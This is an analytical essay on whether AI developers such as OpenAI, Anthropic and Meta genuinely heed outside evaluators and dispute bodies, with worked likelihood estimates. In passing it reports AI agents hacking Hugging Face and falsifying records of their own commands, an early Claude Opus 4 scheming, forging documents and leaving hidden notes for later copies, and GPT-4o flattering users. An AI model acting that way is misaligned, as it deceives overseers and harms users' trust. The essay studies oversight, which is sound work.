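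That response counts in OpenAI's favour. The evaluators had criticised its data, and OpenAI tested the criticism, confirmed it and did the extra work while its own inquiry was still under way. The third visit also produced one of the more alarming findings, that agents had falsified the record of some of their own commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The cases the evaluators found were small experiments, but developers depend on such records to see what their agents are doing. OpenAI also let the evaluators question nine researchers and use its models up to ten times as fast as before.

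A company using evaluators for show might also have invited them back. By 7 August, the evaluators had a draft stating that they could be missing important events, and OpenAI had already promised the public a report, so publishing that draft would have been embarrassing. Still, OpenAI could have pointed to the agreed two days and blamed the complexity of the incident, so the second and third invitations are better evidence of real reliance than the first.

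The agreed scope is evidence against OpenAI. It covered what the agents did and why, but not how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned remedies were adequate. It also ended on 13 July, although agents kept compromising OpenAI's own systems afterwards. At OpenAI's request, the evaluators also considered whether the test's design had contributed to the behaviour. That was a fair question, and the impossible tasks turned out to matter, but it directed attention to the test while questions about OpenAI's own decisions were out of scope.

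The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had proposed more extensive investigations, which would trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's countermeasures would work. These could take weeks or months, and METR acknowledged that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner. OpenAI can reasonably say that six days on site were such a first step.

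The evaluators' tools were another limitation. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for the evaluators to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5 per cent of the attacking agents were copies of the same model. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have detected any.

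The evaluators said OpenAI's redactions mattered little. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the evaluators paraphrased some of the others. The public version still revealed far more than OpenAI's own report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts the outside analysis at 91 pages and OpenAI's report, published the same day, at 37. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticizes OpenAI's report for quoting essentially none of the models' reasoning.

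The most worrying passage in the outside report is a footnote in which Wijk and colleagues admit that fear of deterring future invitations affected how they drafted and redacted it. They explain that METR depends on good working relationships with companies. They stood by their substantive claims, and nothing in the footnote suggests that OpenAI threatened them.

Readers can't tell which sentences would have been harsher without the pressure. The facts are probably the most reliable part, since the evaluators had counts and transcripts to support them. Their praise for OpenAI, including the judgement that the exercise set an "excellent precedent", deserves more skepticism because a wish to encourage the next invitation would most likely affect it. The evaluators do deserve credit for disclosing the pressure, since other reviewers probably feel it and don't mention it.

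A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access given to the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents. An investigator with legal powers wouldn't need to worry about whether the next airline would invite it. But no such body existed for AI in August, and if the investigators had waited for one, the public would have had only OpenAI's 37 pages.

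The investigation counts moderately in OpenAI's favour. The company let outsiders correct its account of what its agents had done, even though this took staff time and caused some embarrassment. Letting them judge the company's own conduct would have been a harder test, and OpenAI did not do that.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

About five weeks after that report came out, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at the company.

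OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes its statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Wall Street Journal's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further but did not publicly explain how.

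*OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduces a post by Korbak, one of the researchers. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave him no examples and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said that, in his exit call, OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied doing so.

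On 8 October, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They also denied being the source of a press report about new OpenAI model designs that would be harder to monitor. They wrote that Wang had accidentally clicked on a sensitive email and had told an executive. OpenAI's first statement mentioned policies on "accessing" information as well as handling it, so the email may be part of its case against her, and the three may not all have lost their jobs for the same reason.

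The link to METR therefore rests mainly on Korbak's account of a conversation. OpenAI disputed the researchers' version of events in general, but did not name the organisation that allegedly received the information or describe the information. The outside contacts could have been proper, or one of the researchers could have sent METR something it had no right to see.

Reviewers depend on a company's staff to tell them what the records leave out, so how the company treats staff who talk to reviewers is evidence of whether it wants outside findings. A developer that wants them has a reason to protect those staff, while one that uses reviewers for show has a reason to make staff cautious. But both kinds of developer need to stop real leaks, and both will sometimes dismiss people for them.

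This makes a single disputed case weak evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that in a given year 4 out of 100 genuine developers dismiss safety staff over a real leak, and 1 does so because the staff were too open with a reviewer. Among 100 performers, the numbers are 4 and 5. An outsider who can't tell the two kinds of dismissal apart can only compare 5 cases with 9, so an estimate of 30 per cent that the developer is genuine falls to about 19. If an inquiry later found a real leak, the estimate would return to 30. If it found that the staff had merely been too open, the estimate would fall to about 8. An observer should therefore mostly wait for better information.

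OpenAI may have innocent reasons for its silence. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz largely sides with the researchers but accepts that a company can have legal, ethical and practical reasons not to publish its case against former staff. Those reasons do less to justify not telling the dismissed researchers, in writing, what they did wrong. If OpenAI really gave Korbak no details, that is harder to excuse than its silence towards the press.

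OpenAI had earlier dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, and another researcher, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in 2024 in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. By Aschenbrenner's account, which Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI #8*, the main official reason was a memo he had shared with outside researchers after removing the confidential parts. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for human-level AI in 2027 or 2028. Mowshowitz thinks this specific explanation made OpenAI look worse, which might be why the company gave a vaguer one in 2026. Two similar disputes are somewhat more suspicious than one, but the fullest account of each comes from the people OpenAI dismissed, and a large company that guards valuable secrets will probably have such disputes from time to time.

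The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext for breaking with METR, but it didn't. METR and Redwood published a summary of their work on OpenAI's monitoring on 22 October, and METR was among the four assessors that OpenAI announced in November. Mother Jones notes that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed. The narrower scope could reflect caution after the dismissals, but METR had proposed an ideal, and a first agreement would probably have fallen short of it anyway.

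Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, the dismissals may make later reviews worse. An engineer who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, and the safest course is to tell evaluators as little as possible. The letter asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI told its staff that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, but as Mowshowitz points out, it would have said so whether or not it meant it. Clear written rules would be better evidence of sincerity because employees could hold the company to them. A sincere company would also give up very little by adopting them.

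### Two warnings before releases in 2025

Reviewers' advice matters most to a developer just before a launch, when following it could delay the release. Two episodes from spring 2025 show how Anthropic and OpenAI handled warnings at that stage, though only Anthropic's came from an outside body.

Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early version of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that the model schemed and deceived more than any other leading model it had studied. In some tests, the model tried to write self-spreading malware, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, and did not consider the model capable of catastrophic harm. Apollo still advised Anthropic not to deploy this version, publicly or inside the company.

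Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. It said its own staff had seen much the same behaviour. It attributed most of the problem to a fault it had not yet fixed in the early version, which made the model follow harmful instructions from whoever set it up. It also noted that Apollo's tests were artificial, since most told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", but it called the increase over the previous model highly concerning. Anthropic did not have results from Apollo's tests on the finished model. It concluded from similar tests of its own that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use, and released it in May.

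Anthropic followed the advice in a narrow sense, because it released a different version from the one Apollo had tested. This is weak evidence of deference. Anthropic already knew about the fault and would presumably have fixed it anyway, and it had always meant to sell a finished model. Its published reply to Apollo doesn't mention the advice against internal use. A comment in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* calls it strange that Anthropic did not bring Apollo back for the final version. A repeat test would have been the obvious way to show that the fix had worked. Lack of time is a plausible innocent explanation, although Anthropic set the release date.

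Publishing the advice is better evidence, because Anthropic could expect headlines about a model so deceptive that its own testers advised against using it. A vaguer summary would have avoided most of those headlines. Fortune (2025) noted that Google and OpenAI had recently drawn criticism for late or missing safety reports, so Anthropic could realistically have stayed silent. The comment about Apollo's absence makes a similar point, calling companies that admit no risks far worse.

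On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that some of the company's expert testers had said before the launch that the model "felt" slightly off, though they had not named sycophancy as the problem. Automatic tests looked good and a small group of trial users liked the update, so OpenAI released it. Four days later it began withdrawing the update, and it later called the launch "the wrong call".

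The episode shows what happened when testers' vague doubts conflicted with favourable numbers, but these testers were OpenAI employees, so it can't show whether the company defers to outside bodies. An outside evaluator with a few days and an uneasy feeling would probably have had no more influence. OpenAI's mistake is easier to see in hindsight, since testers must often feel that a new model is slightly off, and a company that stopped for every such remark would release very little.

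Apollo gave explicit advice, backed by test results, about a version that Anthropic was still changing, while OpenAI's testers expressed mild unease about a version that OpenAI was about to launch. Both companies gave more weight to their own measurements. Anthropic disclosed Apollo's warning at launch, but OpenAI disclosed its testers' doubts only after users had noticed the problem and it needed to explain itself.

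OpenAI promised the larger changes afterwards. It said it would treat problems with model behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when its numerical tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try an update first. None of this gave an outside evaluator a say over launches. The promise to block launches is also difficult to check, because the public usually can't see when OpenAI has blocked one.

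Anthropic said in the system card that it expected to assess future leading models for the same kinds of risk and to change the method as it learned more. It has since used outside reviewers more. METR's October 2025 review covered Claude Opus 4, five months after that model's release, and METR's *Updates* lists a METR evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 from before its 2026 launch. But no public evidence connects these reviews to Apollo's advice, and they don't show what Anthropic would do if an evaluator advised against releasing a finished model.

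### Whether an outside body has ever stopped a release

No leading developer seems to have publicly delayed or cancelled a release because an outside evaluator told it to. Apollo's advice to Anthropic is the closest case, but Anthropic was already fixing that model.

Evaluators have hardly ever expressly advised against a release, perhaps only once or twice, so the absence of a delay is weak evidence of how developers would generally respond to such advice. In its reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall judgement of the risk, even when it thought the evidence was poor. OpenAI did not ask METR whether to release gpt-oss. Many reviews also appear after the model is already in use. Some delays may also have gone unnoticed, because a developer that receives a bad result three weeks before an unannounced launch date can move the date without telling anyone.

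Developers have delayed or withdrawn models on their own initiative. Amodei says that delaying Anthropic's Mythos model put the company at a disadvantage. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, and after the Hugging Face incident it deactivated the research model that had led the attack and barred its own researchers from using it. These decisions can show that a company will give something up for safety, but not that it defers to anyone else, because it acted on its own judgement.

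Suppose two companies each postpone a model by a month, one because its own engineers found a fault and the other because an outside evaluator found a fault that the company's engineers thought harmless. Only the second company has deferred to an outsider. The first can also end its pause whenever its managers are satisfied or a competitor launches. A pause that lasts until an evaluator confirms the repair is much harder to cut short unnoticed.

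Voluntary pauses can have commercial motives too. A company may be short of computing power or want a few more weeks to improve a product. Outsiders should give a pause more credit if the company says in advance what would end it, and if a rival gains from the delay.

Amodei has argued that developers should not make the final decision. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he called for mandatory testing for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control. This is weaker evidence than obeying an unwelcome result would be, because he spoke before Anthropic had anything to lose from a particular test. It is still some evidence, because the rules would also bind Anthropic.

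In a clear voluntary case, someone outside the company would know the planned launch date, the evaluator would be free to say that it had advised against the launch, and the developer would disagree but wait anyway. OpenAI's November agreements are unlikely to produce such a case soon. Under the agreements as announced, the assessors are to look for misbehaviour, test claims and examine OpenAI's methods, but not to say whether OpenAI should release a model.

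## Reading the record of complaint and dispute channels

An outside evaluator may publish two or three reports about a developer in a year, so an observer has few chances to see how the developer responds to criticism. A dispute body can decide thousands of complaints in the same time. Most are minor, but an observer can count how often the developer ignored the decision.

A company may receive few complaints because it has few faults, or because its users don't know where to complain or are afraid to. Suppose two companies each have 10 million users and each wrongs 10,000 of them in a year. At the first, 40 per cent of the people wronged know about the complaint channel and a quarter of those use it, which produces 1,000 complaints. At the second, 2 per cent know about it and 5 per cent of those use it, which produces 10. The second company receives a hundredth as many complaints, even though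 it wrongs users at the same rate.

To find out which explanation is right, an observer needs more than the number of complaints. They could ask users whether they know about the channel, submit a trial complaint, or compare the complaints with an independent count of faults. If complaints rise tenfold in the month after a company adds a link to the channel in its app, most of the earlier silence was probably due to users not knowing about it.

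### Four rates

The table continues the example. The dispute body upholds 300 of the 1,000 complaints against the first company, which carries out 285 of those rulings. It upholds one of the 10 complaints against the second company, which carries out that ruling.

| Rate | Calculation | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints per user | Complaints received, divided by users | 100 per million | 1 per million |
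| Share upheld | Complaints decided for the complainant, divided by all those decided on their merits | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Share of rulings carried out | Rulings the company obeyed, divided by all rulings against it | 285 of 300 (95%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Share unanswered | Cases in which the company failed to respond, divided by all cases sent to it | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 10 |

The second company's perfect compliance rate is less informative than the first company's rate because it is based on a single ruling. A company that obeys only half the rulings against it would still have a 50 per cent chance of a perfect rate after one ruling. The first company's true rate is very probably between 92 and 97 per cent.

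If genuine developers obey 95 per cent of rulings and performers obey 50 per cent, the second company's compliance with its single ruling has a likelihood ratio of 1.9, which raises a 30 per cent estimate that it is genuine to 45 per cent. The first company's 300 rulings would practically settle the question if those percentages were right, but they could easily be wrong. If most rulings require only something easy, such as restoring a deleted photo, a performer would obey nearly all of them too. The 15 rulings that the first company refused therefore deserve more attention than the 285 it accepted, because they may include the only ones that would have required it to redesign a product.

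Unanswered cases can distort the other rates. Suppose the second company ignored 6 of its 10 complaints. If the dispute body closed those 6 without a decision, the share upheld would be 1 of 4. If it decided all 6 for the complainants, a careless reader might conclude that complainants won 7 of 10. Either figure would be little evidence about the company's faults, but its failure to answer 60 per cent of complaints would be some evidence of its attitude.

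### Employee hotlines

Since 2002, American law has required public companies to give employees a confidential way to report accounting concerns. Having a channel therefore doesn't show a company's attitude, but how much employees use it might. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) examined nearly two million reports made to more than 1,000 public companies, using data from NAVEX Global, which runs reporting systems for its clients. About 55 per cent of the reports were about personnel matters such as harassment or discrimination, and only 0.7 per cent were about accounting and finance.

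Companies that received more reports later had fewer government fines and material lawsuits, and paid less in them. In an earlier version of the study, which the two researchers summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), a one-standard-deviation increase in use was associated with 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4 per cent less in settlements. Heavier use was not associated with more reports to outside regulators. If more reports simply meant more misconduct, the companies with more reports should have had more lawsuits.

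The researchers' explanation is that every company has problems and that reports let managers fix them early. *Throw out your assumptions about whistleblowing* (Welch and Stubben, 2020), an article for managers, describes how companies that dislike reports get fewer of them by changing the hotline's phone number, ignoring what comes in, or retaliating against people who speak up. NAVEX Global (2018) adds that many executive teams had stated a goal of zero reports, which a company can easily reach by not telling staff that the system exists.

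These are correlations, and well-run companies may both encourage reports and stay out of court for other reasons. The heavier users were also more profitable and tended to have stronger corporate governance. The result applies less clearly to customers, because an employee can report a problem before it hurts anyone outside the company, while a customer usually complains after the harm. A large number of customer complaints is therefore more likely to be a bad sign.

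Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger (1999), in *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation*, give a less flattering account of why employers set up complaint procedures. They studied internal procedures for discrimination complaints, using federal court decisions, personnel managers' professional journals and a survey of employers. Personnel specialists promoted the procedures as protection against lawsuits, and employers adopted them even though courts then gave little support for that claim. Judges later began to treat such a procedure as a sign that an employer was fair, so the procedures came to provide the protection that the specialists had advertised.

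In 1998 the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer can defend itself in some harassment cases by showing that it took reasonable care, for instance by having a complaint procedure, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use it. Courts have often held that a general fear of retaliation doesn't excuse an employee's silence. A procedure can therefore protect an employer even when employees are too afraid to use it, which gives employers a clear incentive for decoupling.

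The two studies are compatible because one mostly explains why companies adopt a channel and the other compares how much they use it. A company deserves little credit for having a hotline and more for evidence that people trust it. This applies to AI developers in California, where SB 53 requires the large ones to give certain safety staff an anonymous internal channel. A developer that published the number of reports and what it did about them would be going beyond the law. But if reports at OpenAI fell after it dismissed three safety researchers in October, the company might have become safer, or its staff might have become more cautious about reporting.

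### Meta's Oversight Board

Among companies that build leading AI models, Meta has the most developed dispute body, the Oversight Board. Users can appeal to it over posts, and Meta can refer cases to it. The Board chooses which cases to decide, as Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* describes. Because it looks for cases that raise wider questions, the share in which it overrules Meta is not an estimate of how often Meta makes mistakes.

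A case from June 2026 shows the limits of the Board's powers. A user had reported an AI-generated video that sexualised a friend, and Meta had left it up. The Board issued a binding order to remove the video. According to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more to protect regular people*, the Board also recommended that Meta treat such impersonations as non-consensual by default and let users name trusted friends who could report abuse for them. These recommendations could affect everyone on Meta's platforms, but Meta could reject them as long as it responded.

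The Oversight Board's five-year review, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, says Meta has kept its promise to honour the Board's binding rulings, but this is weak evidence of reliance because each ruling requires very little of the company. The Board's recommendations are a better test. The review says Meta has implemented 75 per cent of more than 300, but the Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), published a few months earlier, claimed "implementation or progress" on 74 per cent. The earlier figure includes recommendations on which Meta had only reported progress. The most likely explanation is that the review dropped this qualification. If so, Meta has fully implemented less than 75 per cent.

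The Board checks Meta's claims. The Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* sorts the recommendations into seven categories, separating those that Meta has demonstrably carried out, in full or in part, from those that Meta says it has carried out without publishing proof. Meta's own labels are looser, because "complete" in its *Oversight Board recommendations* covers partial as well as full implementation. Meta's separate label for "work Meta already does" is useful because anyone measuring deference should leave those recommendations out.

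The effects of the changes are harder to verify because most assessments use Meta's internal data, as the company's *Tracking impact* explains. The Board has made some measurements of its own. The Arabic word "shaheed", roughly "martyr", used to cause more removals on Meta's platforms than any other word, because Meta treated it as praise when it appeared near the name of a banned person or group. After the Board objected, Meta made most of the changes it requested, and the Board's data team then found 19.5 per cent more daily posts containing the word among posts with over 50,000 views. Other events could have contributed to that increase, but Meta clearly changed a rule that it had applied very widely.

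Meta also gave up some control when it set up the Board. It funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take back money it has committed. It can still decide how much to commit next, and GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI* mentions "dwindling investment". The Board says it never gets as much access or influence as it would like.

Meta's largest recent change to its rules suggests the same. In January 2025 it announced the end of its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its policy on hateful conduct. In decisions published that April, the Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure. A count of recommendations carried out leaves out advice that the company never asked for, and outside advice could have mattered a great deal to this decision. Meta can fairly say, though, that it never promised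 to consult the Board on everything.

The Board has a growing but limited role over AI. It pushed Meta to label AI-generated material, and Meta has since labelled billions of items. Its cases now include fake celebrity endorsements made with AI, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). In September 2026, however, the Board judged Meta's rules on AI deepfakes inadequate. Bell (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*, notes that Meta had not agreed to many of the Board's recommendations on labelling. Agreement on a subject that the company cares about can evidently be much weaker than the 75 per cent average.

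The Board's binding decisions cover only whether a post stays up, so someone harmed by a chatbot's answer in a private conversation can't get a ruling from it. The Board has started to study chatbots, however. MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta's Oversight Board says* (2026) describes its research on models from Meta, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI. The models refused requests about repressive governments more than twice as often as requests about governments considered more democratic. Meta has to respond to the Board's recommendations, but neither it nor the other companies have to respond to this research.

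In *What We're Working on Next*, Carozza (2026) lists safeguards in large language models among the Board's priorities and says the Board plans to involve more companies. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026* quotes him describing "really preliminary" conversations with some of them. According to GigaLaw's summary of a later Engadget report, Meta had so far declined to let the Board work for others. Meta might reasonably not want to pay for handling its competitors' complaints, or to share with them a body that knows its internal systems. Still, it is awkward for a board that calls itself independent to need the consent of the company it oversees.

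### Out-of-court bodies in the European Union

European users have another route that Meta did not design. Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets them take moderation disputes to any out-of-court body certified by a national regulator. Platforms must engage with these bodies in good faith but don't have to follow their decisions.

The incentives here are almost the reverse of those in Gujarat, where factories chose their auditors. Under Article 21, the complainant chooses the dispute body and the platform generally pays its fees, so a body that wants more business has a reason to please complainants. Certification is supposed to guard against this, and the Act forbids tying the pay of those who decide disputes to the outcome, but there may still be some bias against the platforms.

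Appeals Centre Europe is one of the largest of these bodies. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026, when the Centre received more than 24,000 disputes. About 12,400 of them fell within its scope and contained enough information. Of these, over 10,000 involved Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, about 1,700 involved TikTok and nearly 500 involved YouTube. The Centre uses "upheld" to mean that it agreed with the platform, the opposite of upholding a complaint, so the table avoids the word.

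| Outcome | Decisions | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| For the platform, after reviewing the content | 1,193 | 11.6% |
| For the user, after reviewing the content | 1,714 | 16.7% |
| For the user by default, because the platform did not supply the content | 7,378 | 71.7% |

Users won 59 per cent of the cases in which anyone examined the content, though these figures could also be used to say that they won 88 per cent of their cases. The Centre now puts the 59 per cent first, an improvement on its previous report. Appeals Centre Europe's earlier *Transparency Report* (2025) reported that more than 75 per cent of decisions had overturned the platform, a figure that combined default decisions with reviewed ones.

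Even 59 per cent is not the platforms' error rate. Roughly half of the reviewed decisions concerned posts that the platform had left up after someone reported them as hate speech. Campaign groups submitted many of these in bulk, presumably picking posts that they thought clearly broke the rules. The result also varied by type of dispute. The Centre disagreed with the platform in 63 per cent of reviewed cases about posts left up, 52 per cent of those about posts removed, and 35 per cent of those about suspended accounts, though the last figure rests on fewer than 150 decisions.

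The platforms cooperated least on suspended accounts. Meta supplied the relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, or about 2 per cent. Without that content, the Centre can't judge whether the suspension was fair, so it sends the user a decision in their favour, which the platform can ignore. Users regularly write in to say this isn't what they expected.

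The platforms have some innocent explanations. A company may suspend an account because of a pattern of behaviour, so there may be no single post to send. In some cases the platforms told the Centre they couldn't find the content. They also disagree with the Centre about which disputes Article 21 covers, and regulators are working with both sides on common standards. These explanations account better for a slow start than for a response rate of 2 per cent over a year.

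Nobody knows how often platforms carry out the decisions, because they don't consistently report it. The best evidence comes from disputes brought by three organisations that campaign against hate speech. The Centre reviewed more than 1,000 of their disputes over posts left up and found for the organisations in 68 per cent. It knows of only a handful of cases in which the platform then carried out the decision. In the rest, the platform either rejected the decision or did not reply. Another organisation brought a dispute over a news broadcast about the war in Ukraine that someone had altered with AI to add a false voiceover. The Centre found that the altered broadcast broke TikTok's policy on AI-generated content, but it was still on TikTok in mid-April, after the decision.

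Meta has obeyed the binding rulings of the Board it created and answered its recommendations, but it has mostly failed to give the Appeals Centre what it needs to decide disputes over accounts. Volume explains part of the difference, since the Board decides a few selected cases while the Centre sends thousands. But Meta agreed in 2025 to let the Board review how it disables accounts, so it can evidently assemble records about disabled accounts when it wants to.

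A developer that wanted outside correction would presumably also want it from a body it didn't choose. If 30 per cent of companies that genuinely rely on dispute bodies and 60 per cent of those that use them for show would leave this many account disputes unanswered, the likelihood ratio is 0.5. An initial estimate of 30 per cent that Meta genuinely relies on dispute bodies then falls to about 18 per cent. These percentages are guesses, and the estimate is about social media. Meta could treat evaluators of its AI models quite differently.

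### New York City's law on hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required the employers it covers to publish a summary of a yearly bias audit and tell applicants that they use a hiring tool. The city's consumer and worker protection department enforces the law mainly in response to complaints, which depend on people who can't see the fault they would need to report. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

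Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, sent 155 student investigators to look for audit reports and notices to applicants on the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. The law applies only if a tool replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Each employer with no audit on its website, about 95 per cent of the total, may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell which explanation is true.

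Nearly all of the audits they found reported results that met a common rule of thumb for discrimination, which is that each group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't cover them. An employer could have its tool audited and see the result before asking its lawyers whether the law applied.

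The New York State Comptroller's office audited the city's enforcement and reported in December 2025 that the department had received only two complaints about hiring software in roughly two years. When the auditors called the city's 311 helpline with questions about hiring software, the helpline misdirected three quarters of the calls. They also rechecked 32 companies that the department had reviewed and found at least 17 possible cases of non-compliance, where the department had found one.

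We can therefore infer almost nothing from the two complaints about how many employers broke the law. Applicants who tried to complain often couldn't get through, and most applicants had no reason to try. Rejected applicants usually don't know that software played a part unless the employer tells them. An employer that breaks the law by not telling them also removes their main reason to complain, so the worst offenders might have the fewest complaints against them.

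The auditors' 17 cases were only potential violations, and they involved employers rather than AI developers. But many harms from AI are similarly hard for the victim to see. Someone who got subtly bad medical advice from a chatbot, or whose data an AI agent exposed, may never find out.

### Complaints about AI models

No leading AI developer seems to have an outside body that decides individual complaints about what its models do. A user can flag a bad answer or write to customer support, but the developer then decides the complaint itself. Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act doesn't cover these complaints, because it applies to disputes over what platforms do with their users' content. Transluce, as an invited evaluator, can take disagreements to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, but members of the public can't.

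Some partial substitutes exist. Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many users appeal and how many appeals succeed, so readers can calculate the share of appeals upheld, although no outsider makes the decisions. California's SB 53 lets members of the public report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the law defines these narrowly, mostly as events involving death, injury or catastrophic risk, and the office does not rule on individual grievances. It must publish an anonymised summary of the reports every year from 2027. A low number in the first summary could mean that few incidents occurred or that hardly anyone knew about the channel.

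People who find faults in models have proposed something more ambitious. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, compare AI with software security, where outsiders who find a hole have an established way to report it and can often do so without fear of legal action. Researchers who test AI models have much less protection, and a developer's terms of use may forbid the very test that would reveal the problem. They made three proposals:

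- Researchers should use a standard form for reporting flaws, and follow agreed rules on how to test responsibly.
- Developers should accept reports about a broad range of flaws, and promise not to sue or ban people who look for them in good faith.
- A coordination centre should pass each report to every company it affects.

The last proposal responds to the fact that a trick that gets one model to ignore its safety rules often works on other companies' models too, so a researcher who tells only one developer leaves the others exposed. Many developers pay outsiders who find certain flaws, but these programmes tend to cover security holes or specific kinds of misuse. A finding that a model systematically gave worse advice to one group of people might not fit any category.

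With a shared form and a coordination centre, an observer could calculate the four rates for AI models: reports per user, the share of reports the developer confirmed, the share of confirmed flaws it fixed, and the share of reports it never answered. A developer would have good reasons to delay publishing the details of an unfixed flaw, but few to hide the totals. The totals would still need the checks described above, because a developer that banned researchers for testing its models would receive fewer reports and might advertise the low number.

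The lack of a dispute body reveals little about any one developer at present, because they all lack one and no law requires it. Ruling on disputes over chatbot answers would also be harder than ruling on disputes over moderated posts. Chatbot conversations are private, a model may answer the same question differently the next day, and it isn't obvious what remedy a dispute body could order. Telling a developer to retrain a model because of one bad answer would be harder than telling Meta to restore a photo.

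Account bans would be the easiest to start with, because a developer can reverse them one at a time, like decisions about posts. A developer could send a random sample of rejected appeals to an outside body and publish how often the body disagreed and how often the developer then reversed the ban. This would need no new law and would expose few trade secrets. A sincere developer might not have thought of it, or might consider it less urgent than preventing catastrophes. If one company did it and its competitors still refused after a year or two, their refusal would start to be evidence that they weren't sincere about outside review.

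## Weighing the signs together

An observer can combine several signs by multiplying the starting odds that a developer is genuine by the likelihood ratio of each sign. A starting estimate of 40 per cent is odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. Suppose the developer signs a contract that lets its evaluator publish freely (ratio 3), the evaluator publishes a critical report in full (ratio 2), and the developer leaves most user complaints unanswered (ratio 0.5). The odds become 0.67 × 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 2, which is a probability of 67 per cent.

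This is correct only if the signs are independent, meaning that once we know which kind of developer it is, one sign doesn't help predict another. The first two signs aren't independent. A developer that has given up its veto can't stop a critical report, so the report mostly confirms that the clause exists. Counting the two as a single sign with a likelihood ratio of 3 gives odds of 0.67 × 3 × 0.5, which is about 1, or about 50 per cent.

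Many signs overlap only partly. Suppose that, among developers that sign such a clause, 80 per cent of the genuine ones and 64 per cent of the performers would also let the report appear before a product launch. Early publication then multiplies the odds that a developer is genuine by 1.25, which raises the estimated probability to 56 per cent.

To spot overlap between signs, it helps to ask whether a developer that had already produced the earlier ones for show would have found the new one any harder to produce.

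### How hard each sign is to fake

The kinds of evidence can be ranked roughly as follows, starting with the hardest to fake:

1. Giving way on an expensive, unwelcome finding that the developer could have quietly ignored. A performer would pay the full cost and get little credit for it.
2. Fixes that an outsider has tested. The developer has to do the work, although it may pick the cheap fixes.
3. Contract terms that give up control over access and publication. The developer takes a risk before it knows the findings, but a narrow scope can make the risk small.
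4. The record with a dispute body that the developer didn't choose. Thousands of cases are hard to stage, but most cost little to settle.
5. Changes that the developer reports and nobody has checked.
6. The choice of reviewer and the source of its money. A rich developer can hire a respected reviewer and then limit what it sees.
7. Pledges, accords and announcements.

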